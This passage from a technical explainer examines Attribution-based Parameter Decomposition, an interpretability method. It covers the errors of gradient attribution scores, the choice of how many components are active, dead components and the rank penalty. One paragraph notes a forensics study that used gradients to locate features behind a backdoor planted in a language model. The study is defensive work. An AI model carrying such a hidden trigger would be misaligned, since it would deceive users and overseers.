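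| Network | Loss | Mixing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Squared error | Yes | Handles all 100 features, with an advantage that depends on mixing |
| Bhagat and colleagues, clean labels | Squared error | No | No better than computing 50 and ignoring 50 |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Fourth power | No | Handles all 100 features about equally well |

The naive solution had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of the new network. Every power above 2 that the researchers tried (from 2.5 to 8) produced the same kind of solution, and restoring the random embedding made no difference.

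The researchers also found that the network's output weights identify each feature by the set of neurons it switches on. Each feature has its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. To check that the set determines the output, the researchers moved the values produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons. For every pair with sets of equal size, the network's strongest output was the second feature. Weights built from the sets and three numbers give a loss within 13% of the trained network's.

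Independent work supports the finding that the choice of loss matters. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks with more features than neurons. They measured cross-talk, the amount by which reading out one feature picks up the others, and compared it with the theoretical minimum. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, while those trained on fourth-power error were within 0.02% of it. Borobia and colleagues warn that a random arrangement of features also comes close to the minimum, so low cross-talk alone would not prove that a network had learned a clever arrangement.

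The repaired network is a better test for APD than the original because there is a fairly complete account of what a decomposition of it should find. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim planned to try APD and its successor on it, but their July 2026 paper did not include that test.

### The lack of independent replications

APD's code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of its decompositions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, credits the recovery of ground-truth mechanisms to the original paper and describes the scalability and interpretation of parameter decomposition as still under evaluation.

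Independent tests would be particularly useful because Braun and colleagues often had to tune APD's settings extensively before it found the correct solution. A researcher can recognise the correct solution on a test network and stop tuning, but cannot do this on a network that nobody understands. Braun and colleagues did find the larger test models less sensitive to settings, and they suggest that interference in very small networks made the problem worse.

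The closest thing to a replication is *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which applied a different method to the same three kinds of network and also reported recovering their mechanisms. All three of its authors had worked on APD. The paper added two harder networks, a superposition model with an extra identity matrix in its hidden layer and a deeper version of the cross-layer model, and found both unmanageably difficult to decompose correctly with APD.

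## Gradient attributions and where they mislead

Braun and colleagues suspected that APD's attribution scores were one reason it needed so much tuning. APD uses these scores to choose which components to train on each input, but they only estimate the effect of removing each component alone, which APD never measures directly.

### From ablation to a score

Removing component $P_c$ from the target network leaves the weights $\theta^*-P_c$. For output entry $o$, a Taylor expansion around the target's weights gives the effect of the removal:

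$$f_o(x|\theta^*)-f_o(x|\theta^*-P_c)=\nabla f_o\cdot P_c-\tfrac12\,P_c^\top H_o P_c+\dots$$

Here $\nabla f_o$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight, and the matrix $H_o$, the Hessian, describes how those rates change in turn. APD keeps only the first term, which is the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the component's entry. It then takes the root mean square over the $d_L$ outputs:

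$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o}\big(\nabla f_o\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

Squaring stops a rise in one output from cancelling a fall in another. But it also lets a component that only causes faint interference across all the outputs score as high as the component that computes one of them. In a network with 100 outputs, for example, a component that changes one output by 1 and a component that changes every output by 0.1 both score 0.1.

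Dropping the later terms is safe for a small step, because halving $P_c$ halves the first-order term but quarters the second-order term. Fully ablating a component is usually not a small step. In the toy model of superposition, for example, a correct component is a whole column of $W$, and removing it cuts the feature's only path through the network.

Depth alone can make the estimate wrong. The two-weight network from the section on the loss function multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. At $x=1$, removing both weights lowers the output from 6 to 0, but a component containing both scores 12. Each weight's gradient is computed with the other weight held fixed, so the score counts the same product twice. A component containing only one of the two weights would get the correct score of 6. In a chain of $L$ such layers, a component spanning all of them would score $L$ times its real effect.

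The first-order estimate also double-counts in the superposition model, because the model uses $W$ twice. In the pentagon example with arrows of length one and a bias of −0.31, the first feature's output is 0.69 when only that feature is on at full strength. Removing the feature's component lowers this output to 0, a change of 0.69, but the first-order estimate is 2. APD still selects the right component because the other four score zero. It can tolerate scores that are far too high or too low as long as they rank the components correctly.

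### Saturation and cancellation

Gradient attributions can also rank components in the wrong order, as two very small networks show. The first has the output $\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$, the sigmoid function, which flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1. Suppose one component supplies all of $w=6$. The output is 0.998 and the slope there is only 0.0025, so the component scores about 0.015. Removing it sets $w$ to 0 and lowers the output to 0.5, so its real effect is about 0.50.

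| $w$ supplied by the component | Output | Score | Real effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.136 | 0.453 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 0.498 |

Above about $w=1.5$, the score falls while the real effect keeps growing. If a network had three such outputs, each with its own component, APD would rank the components in reverse order of importance.

The other network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1+w_2)$, where one component supplies $w_1=1$ and another supplies $w_2=-2$. The sum is −1, so the output is 0. Small changes to either weight don't change the output, so both components score 0. This is correct for the first component, but removing the second raises the output to 1.

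This mistake is harmless if APD leaves out both components, because the output is still 0. But if APD selects the component with $w_1$ for another function it performs on the same input, the neuron switches on in the sparse pass although it is off in the target network.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on such estimates comes from attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a less compute-intensive substitute for activation patching. Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with its value on a different prompt and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by a gradient. APD removes weights instead of swapping activations, so the evidence applies to it only indirectly.

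Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that the estimate beat existing automated methods at identifying the parts of a network responsible for a task. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* cites this paper to support its claim that gradient attributions are often poor approximations, although the 2023 paper's main result favours them.

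In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It outperformed the other fast methods they tried but missed some important parts of the models. One cause was saturation in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. The softmax function that sets the attention weights flattens out much like a sigmoid, so when nearly all the attention is on one word, the gradients for the quantities that determine those weights almost vanish. The researchers corrected this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

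The other cause was cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects on the output. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. The researchers reduced this problem by blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

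Gradient attributions may be less reliable in APD than they were in these models. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation did less harm when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt. APD can't average its scores this way because it selects components separately for each input. The paper also reports Nanda's conjecture that the estimates may get worse for coarser parts such as whole layers, where a larger change may have a more nonlinear effect. This could also be a problem for APD, since one of its components can span every layer.

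In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five parts with the largest real effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested two more accurate estimates. One adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, and the other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the old and new activations. The table gives some of their results for recalling facts and for working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

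| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 17% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | Too expensive |

In Zhang and Wang's tests, the lowest error for plain attribution patching was 7%, on a number-comparison task. The errors came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and the curvature at the altered part was almost useless for predicting them. They conclude that local repairs, which would include recalculating the softmax, are incomplete.

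For APD, the order of the attribution estimates matters more than the size of their errors. On the number-comparison task in GPT-2, the five attention heads with the highest estimates matched the true top five only about 70% of the time. On the names task, one head ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution patching. A method that keeps only the few highest scores would probably have missed that head.

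Errors in individual scores don't always change researchers' conclusions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) checked a gradient-based result by directly ablating each of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. This confirmed that circuits found on one task were faithful only on that task, while circuits found on a mixture of two tasks were faithful on both. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, still includes gradient attribution among its stable methods, describing it as scalable and needing little compute, but dependent on a local linear approximation.

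Scores can also be too high. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used gradients to look for the features behind a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in a model) that involved French output. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the French text, even if intervening on it did not control the backdoor. The researchers therefore treated attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside ablation and steering.

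*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also objects that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised these checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for methods that highlight the parts of an image relevant to a network's prediction. They found that some of the maps depended on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

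The checks are a weaker argument against APD than they may seem. One of them replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the map changes. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps made from the gradient alone changed a lot, but maps that multiplied the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird. The outline remained because the input image stays the same when the weights change. APD's score is more like the second kind of map, since it is also a product, but it multiplies the gradient by parts of the weights, so random weights would change both factors.

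### How a wrong score trains the wrong component

In circuit discovery, researchers can use gradient scores to shortlist parts of a model. Kramár and colleagues recommend ablating the highest-scoring parts one by one, which exposes those that scored too high. Parts that scored too low are the more serious problem, because they never reach the shortlist.

APD acts on the scores without any such check. If it selects the wrong component, the same feedback that separates mechanisms when the scores are right strengthens that component instead.

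The sigmoid network can illustrate this if it gets a second output. Suppose that component A supplies $w=6$ and scores 0.015, while component B mainly handles another feature but causes some faint interference on the second output, enough to score 0.05. (Both scores leave out the same averaging factor.) With room for one component, the process could go as follows:

1. APD selects B and leaves out A.
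2. Without A, $w$ is 0 in the sparse pass, and the first output is 0.5 instead of 0.998.
3. The minimality loss pushes B to supply the missing weight. The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, about a hundred times its slope at 6, so B receives a strong push. A receives none.
4. As B grows, the two components together supply more than the target's weight of 6, and the faithfulness loss pushes both down. On these inputs, only B has a minimality loss to push it back up.
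5. B takes over the weight while keeping its original job, and A shrinks. If no other input uses A, it can become a dead component.

The faithfulness loss cannot prevent this transfer because it depends only on the sum of the components. The simplicity loss may penalize it if B needs a higher rank to do both jobs than to do one, but it doesn't indicate that the weight belongs in A.

Training doesn't correct the score either. For a given input, the gradients come from the target network, which never changes, so each weight contributes to the score at a fixed rate. Supplying $w=6$ adds 0.015 to any component's score. B will continue to win on these inputs only because of its interference. On similar inputs, a third component may win and learn part of the same mechanism, which could then be spread over several components.

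If a component scores too high, the sparse pass often produces a wrong output, which raises the loss. But minimizing the loss improves the selected component instead of deselecting it. In the earlier example of an expert with the wrong weights, the output was already correct, so the mistake did not raise the loss at all.

### No test has isolated the scores

This feedback follows from the training procedure, but how often it spoiled an actual APD run is unknown. Braun and colleagues say only that the scores might be one reason APD lacks robustness. They cite other researchers' findings on attribution patching, particularly the problem with saturated softmax functions.

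Saturated softmax functions cannot explain any difficulties in the paper's experiments, because its test networks had no attention and used only ReLU. The cancellation example could still occur in those networks, since a ReLU is also flat for negative inputs, and so could double counting across layers. But the ablation tests after training suggest that the attribution scores were good enough for most components.

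APD failed on the smallest superposition model until the team took the gradients from the summed components instead of the target network. This change was the closest thing to a test of the attribution scores, and it shows that the source of the gradients can determine whether APD succeeds. But both versions are first-order estimates, so the result doesn't show that the approximation caused the failure.

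The improved results in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* do not show whether the gradient scores caused APD's failures, because the new method replaced the scores, the fixed number of active components and the full-size components all at once. The paper attributes a specific error in an APD decomposition, in the output matrix of the network with 100 functions, to a poor choice of $k$. Neither it nor the APD paper reports an experiment that changes only the accuracy of the scores, and nobody else appears to have published one.

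Researchers could run such an experiment on the toy networks by using APD with each kind of score, keeping all other settings the same, and comparing the recovered mechanisms. Testing every combination of ablations is infeasible, but removing components one at a time takes only one forward pass per component for a whole batch. For the superposition model with 40 features and 50 components, that means 50 forward passes per training step, compared with the 40 backward passes that the gradient scores already need.

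### Integrated gradients and learned masks

Braun and colleagues propose two replacements for the scores. One is integrated gradients, which follows the gradient along the whole path of the ablation instead of taking it at the starting point. For a single component, the result is exact:

$$\int_0^1\nabla f_o\big(\theta^*-(1-t)P_c\big)\cdot P_c\,dt=f_o(\theta^*)-f_o(\theta^*-P_c)$$

In practice, one averages the gradient over a few points. Five evenly spaced points are enough to get 0.498 for the sigmoid example. But the right-hand side of the equation is the difference between two outputs. APD could obtain this difference by running the network once without the component, so there is little reason to approximate it with several gradients.

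Integrated gradients would save work only if all components shared one path. An obvious choice is to scale all the target's weights together from zero to their full values, and to use the average gradient along the way to score every component. The paper does not specify a path, and the choice matters:

| Example | APD's score | Removing the component alone | Shared path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, one component supplying 6 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
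| Sigmoid, either of two components supplying 6 each | 0.00004 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, the component supplying −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-weight network, both weights in one component | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The second row shows that even perfect measurements of single ablations can mislead. Each of the two components seems unnecessary because the other keeps the output close to 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. The shared path detects this. But it fails on the ReLU example, because the two weights shrink in proportion and their sum stays negative all the way to zero. APD counts a component as inactive only if it can be removed in any combination with the others, and neither path covers every combination.

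Integrated gradients have helped unevenly in language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes an extension of attribution patching that uses them to find more faithful circuits. In Zhang and Wang's tests, integrated gradients with ten steps cut the error from 18% to 3% on the names task in GPT-2, but only from 69% to 64% on facts in Pythia-410M. Coarse steps may not fully explain the remaining error on facts, since a different correction that used five steps also left an error of 64%. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

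The second-order correction takes less compute, but it would do little for APD's worst cases. Applied to the weights, it gives the exact answer of 6 for the two-weight network, but it raises the sigmoid estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059 and leaves the ReLU estimate at 0. It can also overshoot when the change is large, as it did on the names task in Pythia-410M, where it more than doubled the error.

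The other proposal is to learn a mask for each component on each input. A mask is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the component, and training lowers the masks as far as it can without changing the output. In the sigmoid example, the mask starts at 1, where lowering it barely changes the output, so training lowers it at first. The output falls to 0.953 at a mask of 0.5 and to 0.818 at 0.25, and this growing error eventually stops the mask from falling further. Unlike a gradient taken at a single point, the mask leaves the flat region and reaches values where the component clearly affects the output.

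Masks can still miss cancellation. If training lowers both masks in the ReLU example at the same rate, the output stays at 0 and both components appear unnecessary. The effect of the component that supplies −2 shows up only when that component is removed and the other is kept, so the result depends on which combinations are tested during training. Fitting separate masks for every input also takes a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* later developed this proposal by training small functions to predict how far each component can be ablated, and by testing the predictions with random ablations.

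Work on locating circuits gives some support to learned scores, but not to every kind of mask. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a trained attribution method that significantly outperformed every baseline tested, including gradient methods and two mask-learning methods. All of these methods scored fixed parts of a finished model. APD changes its components at every training step, so any masks it learned for them would have to keep adapting.

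## Fixing the number of active components in advance

Attribution scores rank the components but don't determine how many an input needs. The researcher must choose the number to keep, $k$, before training, and would have to do so even if the scores were perfect. If an input uses three mechanisms and APD keeps only two components, the sparse pass must either miss one mechanism or get two of them from the same component.

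### Sharing selections across a batch

The simplest rule is top-k, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components on every input. It suits data where every input uses the same number of mechanisms, but in the test networks that number varies from input to input. In the network with 100 ReLU functions, an input has one active feature on average. About 37% of inputs have none, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. With $k=1$, top-k would therefore keep the right number of components on only about 37% of inputs.

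Batch top-k fixes only the total for a whole batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced it so that sparse autoencoders could use more latents on complex inputs and fewer on simple ones. Braun and colleagues adopted it so that they wouldn't have to set a number for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives a formal definition for autoencoders. With APD's scores in place of latent activations, the rule for a batch of $B$ inputs becomes:

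$$\mathcal{I}=\underset{|\mathcal{S}|=Bk}{\arg\max}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{S}}A_c(x_b)$$

Each pair $(b,c)$ stands for one component on one input, and $\mathcal{I}$ contains the $Bk$ pairs with the highest scores. In the made-up example below, $k=1$ and there are four inputs, so both rules select four pairs.

| Features on | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top-k keeps | Batch top-k keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
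| None | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | B | Nothing |
| A's | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | A | A |
| B's and C's | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B | B and C |
| C's | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | C | C |

Batch top-k also allows $k$ to be below 1. In the small superposition model, 77% of inputs have no active feature, but ordinary top-k would still have to keep at least one component on each of them.

In the example, batch top-k has the same effect as a single cutoff anywhere between 0.03 and 0.50. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes a similar point about autoencoders in terms of constrained optimisation. Top-k has a separate multiplier (roughly, a penalty for being active) for each input, while batch top-k has one for the whole batch. A shared cutoff works only if scores from different inputs are comparable. Suppose a feature is active at full strength on one input, and a component that carries a tenth of its mechanism scores 0.10.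 On another input, a feature is active at strength 0.05, and the component that carries its whole mechanism scores 0.05, so batch top-k selects it after the component that carries only a tenth of a mechanism.

The components selected for one input also depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Autoencoders avoid this after training by switching to a fixed threshold, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. To test how APD handled inputs with a single active feature, Braun and colleagues selected components on ordinary batches and then discarded all the other inputs. A batch containing only single-feature inputs could have produced different selections.

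### Choosing k when the answer is known

If features switch on independently, a natural choice for $k$ is the average number of active features per input. The values that Braun and colleagues settled on are sometimes above this average and sometimes below it:

| Target network | Features × probability | Average active features | Chosen $k$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 × 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.84 |
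| Superposition, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 × 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 ReLU functions, one or two layers | 100 × 0.01 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Hand-coded network, 4 functions | 4 × 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 1.11 |

No fixed rule links the last three columns. Sharkey told Filan that the team chose $k$ by searching for values that recovered the toy models' ground-truth mechanisms, which they could do because they knew those mechanisms in advance.

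The larger superposition model is the most surprising case, since APD recovered its mechanisms almost perfectly with half as many selections as active features, possibly because weak features matter little. If scores rise with a feature's strength, APD mostly left out the weaker half of the active features. Strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, so that half contributes only an eighth of the total squared strength. The bias also suppresses weak features. In the earlier pentagon example, with arrows of length one, a feature weaker than 0.31 produces no output, so omitting it from the sparse pass adds no error. The paper doesn't explain why it used this number of selections, and this account may be incomplete.

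For the ReLU networks, the researchers chose a $k$ above the average number of active features so that almost no batch would contain more active features than component selections. This was meant to let APD learn from rare inputs with many active features and give it little reason to put two functions into one component.

The size of the resulting surplus depends on the batch size, which the paper gives as 256 when explaining the choice of $k$ but as 2,048 in its list of training settings.

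| | Batch of 256 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Selections at $k=1.28$ | 327 | 2,621 |
| Average number of active features | 256 | 2,048 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 16 | 45 |
| Average surplus of selections | 71 | 573 |
| Surplus in standard deviations | 4.5 | 12.7 |

With either batch size, APD makes about 28% more selections than there are active features on average, but the explanation for the choice of $k$ fits the smaller batch better. With 256 inputs, the active features would outnumber the selections in only about one batch in 100,000, and the one-layer run had 40,000 steps. With 2,048 inputs, a $k$ of about 1.10 would have left the same margin of 4.5 standard deviations, so most of the surplus would have been unnecessary.

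The effective surplus may have been even larger, because about half of the active features are negative. The ReLU of a negative number is zero, so the neurons should have little to compute for those features.

### Partial and merged components

APD makes a fixed number of component selections per batch, even when the batch has fewer active features. The extra selections go to the components with the next-highest attribution scores, which often contain a small part of a mechanism that is mostly in another component.

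Suppose component A contains 80% of the weights for one function and component B contains the other 20%. If APD can select only A, the minimality loss pushes A to learn the missing 20%. If APD can select B as well, the two together produce the correct output, so the minimality loss no longer pushes them to change. The simplicity penalty discourages the split only weakly. With the exponent of 0.9 that the team used on these networks, the penalty is about 5% higher for an 80/20 split than for a single component.

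Braun and colleagues found such partial components in the one-layer network. With its usual selections at $k=1.28$, APD had a low error on every feature. When they allowed only one component per input, on inputs with one active feature, the error was large for a considerable minority of features. The features with the largest errors in this test also tended to use the most components on ordinary batches.

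Lowering $k$ by 22%, to 1, reduced the number of features with large errors but increased the number of components that each carried two complete functions. The two-layer network showed the same trade-off.

The researchers attribute the merged components to too few selections. At $k=1$, roughly half of the batches contain more active features than selections. If one component handles both feature 7 and feature 20, APD can reconstruct the output for an input with both features using a single selection, which lowers the minimality loss. But the simplicity loss rises, because it penalizes the complexity of both functions even when only one feature is active.

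This incentive is weak for any given pair of features. Both are on together in one input out of 10,000, so only about one in five batches of 2,048 inputs contains such an input. The shortage alone may therefore not explain the mergers. The shared cutoff may also contribute, since strong features can take two selections while faint ones get none, which would make selections scarce even in batches where the total number should be enough.

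Restricting each component to rank one in every layer largely solved both problems in the two-layer network. A rank-one component can't fully represent two of these functions, so the researchers could lower $k$ without causing mergers. They hardly needed to, because the partial components almost disappeared even at $k=1.28$. However, the restriction only makes sense if the mechanisms have rank one, which researchers can't check in advance on an unfamiliar network. It would break up a rank-two mechanism, such as one that rotates the circle of weekdays.

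Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. According to *A is for Absorption* (2024), top-k autoencoders are hard to use on very small toy models because they learn incorrect features if $k$ is too large for the size of the autoencoder. The researchers replaced their four-feature model with a twelve-feature one and trained a batch top-k autoencoder on it with $k=2$, close to the average of 2.14 active features. The autoencoder still showed absorption, an error in which the latent for a general feature stays off when a more specific one is on. Setting $k$ close to the average number of active features therefore doesn't guarantee correct features, at least in autoencoders.

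### Machinery that every input uses

Setting $k$ from the number of active features assumes that each feature has its own component and that no other components are needed. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ of the 100-function network, which carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream, may violate this assumption.

APD divided this matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* instead found 50 rank-one pieces, many of which were active even when only one feature was on. It interprets them as a single rank-50 component that makes up the whole matrix. Both methods split the input matrix into one piece per feature.

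Geometry gives a reason to doubt the 100-way split. Each feature produces its own pattern of values across the 50 neurons, but 100 patterns can't all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions. A piece of $W_{\text{out}}$ that handles feature 7's pattern will therefore usually respond to feature 20's as well. The ReLU can filter out this kind of interference in the input matrix, but no nonlinearity follows the output matrix, so removing the supposedly irrelevant pieces would change the output.

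*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's error to a poorly chosen $k$ but doesn't say whether $k$ was too high or too low. One of the paper's experiments suggests it was too low. The new method has no $k$, but it has a penalty that limits how many pieces are active. When the researchers made this penalty too strong, the output matrix broke into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature, and the decomposition reproduced the network's output poorly. When they made it too weak, several pieces of the input matrix responded to the same feature, much like APD's partial components.

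A small $k$ can also allow too few selections when all features share a component. A component for the whole output matrix would be needed on every input with at least one active feature, about 1,300 of the 2,048 inputs in a batch. If each of the 2,048 active features also needs a component for its part of the input matrix, the batch needs about 3,350 selections, which requires a $k$ of 1.63. With a $k$ of 1.28, APD has only 2,621. It can avoid the shortage by dividing the output matrix among the components for individual features, so that the matrix doesn't need selections of its own.

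But if negative features need no components, because their ReLU is zero, the correct decomposition would need only about 1,830 selections, and a $k$ of 1.28 would have been large enough. The simplicity penalty is another possible cause, since it would apply to all 50 ranks whenever APD selected the whole matrix. Neither paper reports running APD on this network with a larger $k$, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

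The error also shows a weakness in choosing $k$ by searching for the expected answer. The team expected 100 components, one per function, each covering both matrices. If that was wrong for the output matrix, searching for settings that produced this result would have favoured a $k$ that gave the wrong decomposition.

Sharkey and Filan discussed a similar case, a superposition model with a rotation inserted in the hidden layer. Every input uses all ranks of the rotation, so APD should assign the rotation to a single component that is always active, alongside the components for individual features. Sharkey thought APD should be able to find this decomposition, but couldn't remember whether the team had made it work. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* later reported that APD fails on a version with an identity matrix in place of the rotation.

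APD keeps biases active on every input, which exempts them from selection. Researchers could do the same for other parts of the network that are always active, but they would need to know which weights to exempt, and the decomposition is partly meant to find that out.

A network might use all of its mechanisms on every input. Sharkey thought this could be true of small networks trained on modular addition or group multiplication. APD would then return the original network as one component. He was willing to accept this result because some networks may not divide any further.

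### Components that stop learning

The researcher must also choose the total number of components. Braun and colleagues started with more than they expected to need because components often died during training:

| Target network | Components at the start | Components wanted | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 40 features | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 200 | 100 | 100 |

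Sharkey told Filan that he expected the starting number of components to be closer to twice the number of mechanisms than to a hundred times that number. When Filan asked what happens if the total is slightly wrong, Sharkey couldn't recall exactly. In some cases APD learned many reasonable features but missed others, and in other cases the result was much noisier and training failed. Dead components also occur in sparse autoencoders, where researchers have devised remedies such as reinitialising the dead components during training.

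The loss function helps to explain why a dead component rarely recovers. In the one-layer run, 2,621 selections shared among 130 components come to about 20 per component in each batch. A component that never scores highly enough gets none. Only the faithfulness loss still trains it, and the gradient of that loss is the same for every component:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}}{\partial P_c}=-2\Big(\theta^*-\sum_{c'}P_{c'}\Big)$$

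The right-hand side doesn't depend on $c$. It contains the difference between the target weights and the sum of the components, but no information about which mechanism a dead component could take over. Once the components add up to the target weights, this gradient is zero and the dead component stops changing.

A component that APD selects on some inputs still gets no minimality gradient on inputs where APD wrongly leaves it out. Filan suggested also training the components left out on an input to matter less on that input. Sharkey thought this could be useful, but didn't remember the team trying it. He pointed out that the version of APD with an $L_p$ penalty did something similar, since it penalised every component's attribution.

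Top-k selection can also cause sudden jumps during training. Suppose the cutoff is 0.100, and two components score 0.101 and 0.099 on the same input. A tiny update can reverse their order, so the next sparse pass uses different weights and its output changes abruptly. The gradient doesn't account for this change because it treats the current selection as fixed. With batch top-k, a change in scores on one input can also deactivate a component on another. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that such discontinuities tend to make training unstable. It attributes part of its method's robustness to avoiding them and to letting gradients reach almost every piece of the decomposition on every input.

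### How sensitive is APD to k?

The two papers differ on how much the choice of $k$ matters. In their January 2025 paper, Braun and colleagues wrote that the weights of the loss terms significantly influenced APD's results, and that $k$ did too, but "to a lesser extent". The learning-rate schedule, the number of training steps, the exponent in the simplicity penalty and the batch size usually had little influence. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* called $k$ "hyper-sensitive" and listed the need to choose it among the main obstacles to using APD.

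The later paper supports its stronger wording by referring to the earlier paper's finding that a $k$ that is too high or too low makes good components harder to find, and cites no new experiments with APD. The wording may reflect unpublished experience with APD, but the paper was also making the case for a replacement. The original ranking is not firm evidence either, because Braun and colleagues said that many differences between their settings did not come from rigorous tests, and they expected more uniform settings to work about as well.

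Sharkey was more cautious in his interview with Filan, also in June 2025. He named $k$ as one of the settings that a more robust method should remove. But when Filan asked about the total number of components, he said it was hard to tell which setting was most sensitive because so many had to be right at once.

In the published comparison, changing $k$ between 1.28 and 1 had a moderate effect. It altered which mistakes APD made on the ReLU networks but didn't destroy the decomposition. Two values on one kind of network can't show how quickly the results get worse outside that range. Testing the ranking directly would require a sweep over many values of $k$ with the loss weights held constant, and a matching sweep over the loss weights. Neither paper reports either sweep.

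The disagreement may arise partly because the papers focus on different networks. Researchers know the feature probabilities for the test networks and can estimate $k$ to within about a factor of two before tuning, but nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses on a given input. The minimality loss can't be used to choose $k$, because it generally falls as $k$ rises and is almost zero when APD keeps every component, provided the components add up to the target weights.

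## The simplicity penalty, shrinkage and the balance of losses

Choosing $k$ limits how many components APD can use on an input, but not how much of the network each one can contain. The simplicity penalty keeps APD from returning the whole target network as one component, but it also makes the components' parameter vectors too short. APD's results depend heavily on the penalty's weight relative to the other losses.

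### From rank to singular values

In place of rank, APD penalizes the singular values of each matrix in a component:

$$\lVert P_{c,l}\rVert_p^p=\sum_m|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

This is the Schatten-$p$ norm, raised to the power $p$. At $p=1$ it is the sum of the singular values, also called the nuclear norm. *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm* (Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty approximates rank more closely as $p$ approaches 0. Below $p=1$, however, the penalty is no longer convex, which makes it harder to minimize. The table gives its value for four small matrices.

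| Singular values | Rank | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| 2 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.10 |
| 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 | 2.07 | 2.38 | 2.73 | 2.83 |

The first and last matrices have the same size (the sum of the squared singular values is 4), and the penalty correctly favours the one with rank one. But Braun and colleagues used only $p=0.9$ and $p=1$, where the penalty is much more sensitive to size than rank is. At $p=1$, removing the faint second direction from the third matrix lowers the penalty by 0.1, while halving the second matrix lowers it by 2 without changing the rank.

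Filan liked that rank ignores the choice of basis, so that an identity matrix counts the same as "a weird rotation and scaling" on the same number of dimensions. The practical penalty is also unaffected by rotation, but it does change with scaling. At $p=1$, it also doesn't stop APD from splitting a rank-one mechanism between two selected components, because the penalties on 0.8 and 0.2 of the mechanism add up to the penalty on the whole.

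### Avoiding a singular value decomposition at every step

Calculating the singular values directly would take a lot of compute. The run on the one-layer network with 100 functions decomposed two matrices and started with 130 components, so it would have needed 260 singular value decompositions per step, or more than 10 million over its 40,000 steps. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016) write in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms* that algorithms which decompose the whole matrix at each iteration are too slow or even impractical for large problems.

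APD avoids this by storing each matrix as a sum of outer products. It then penalizes the product of the two vectors' lengths instead of the singular value:

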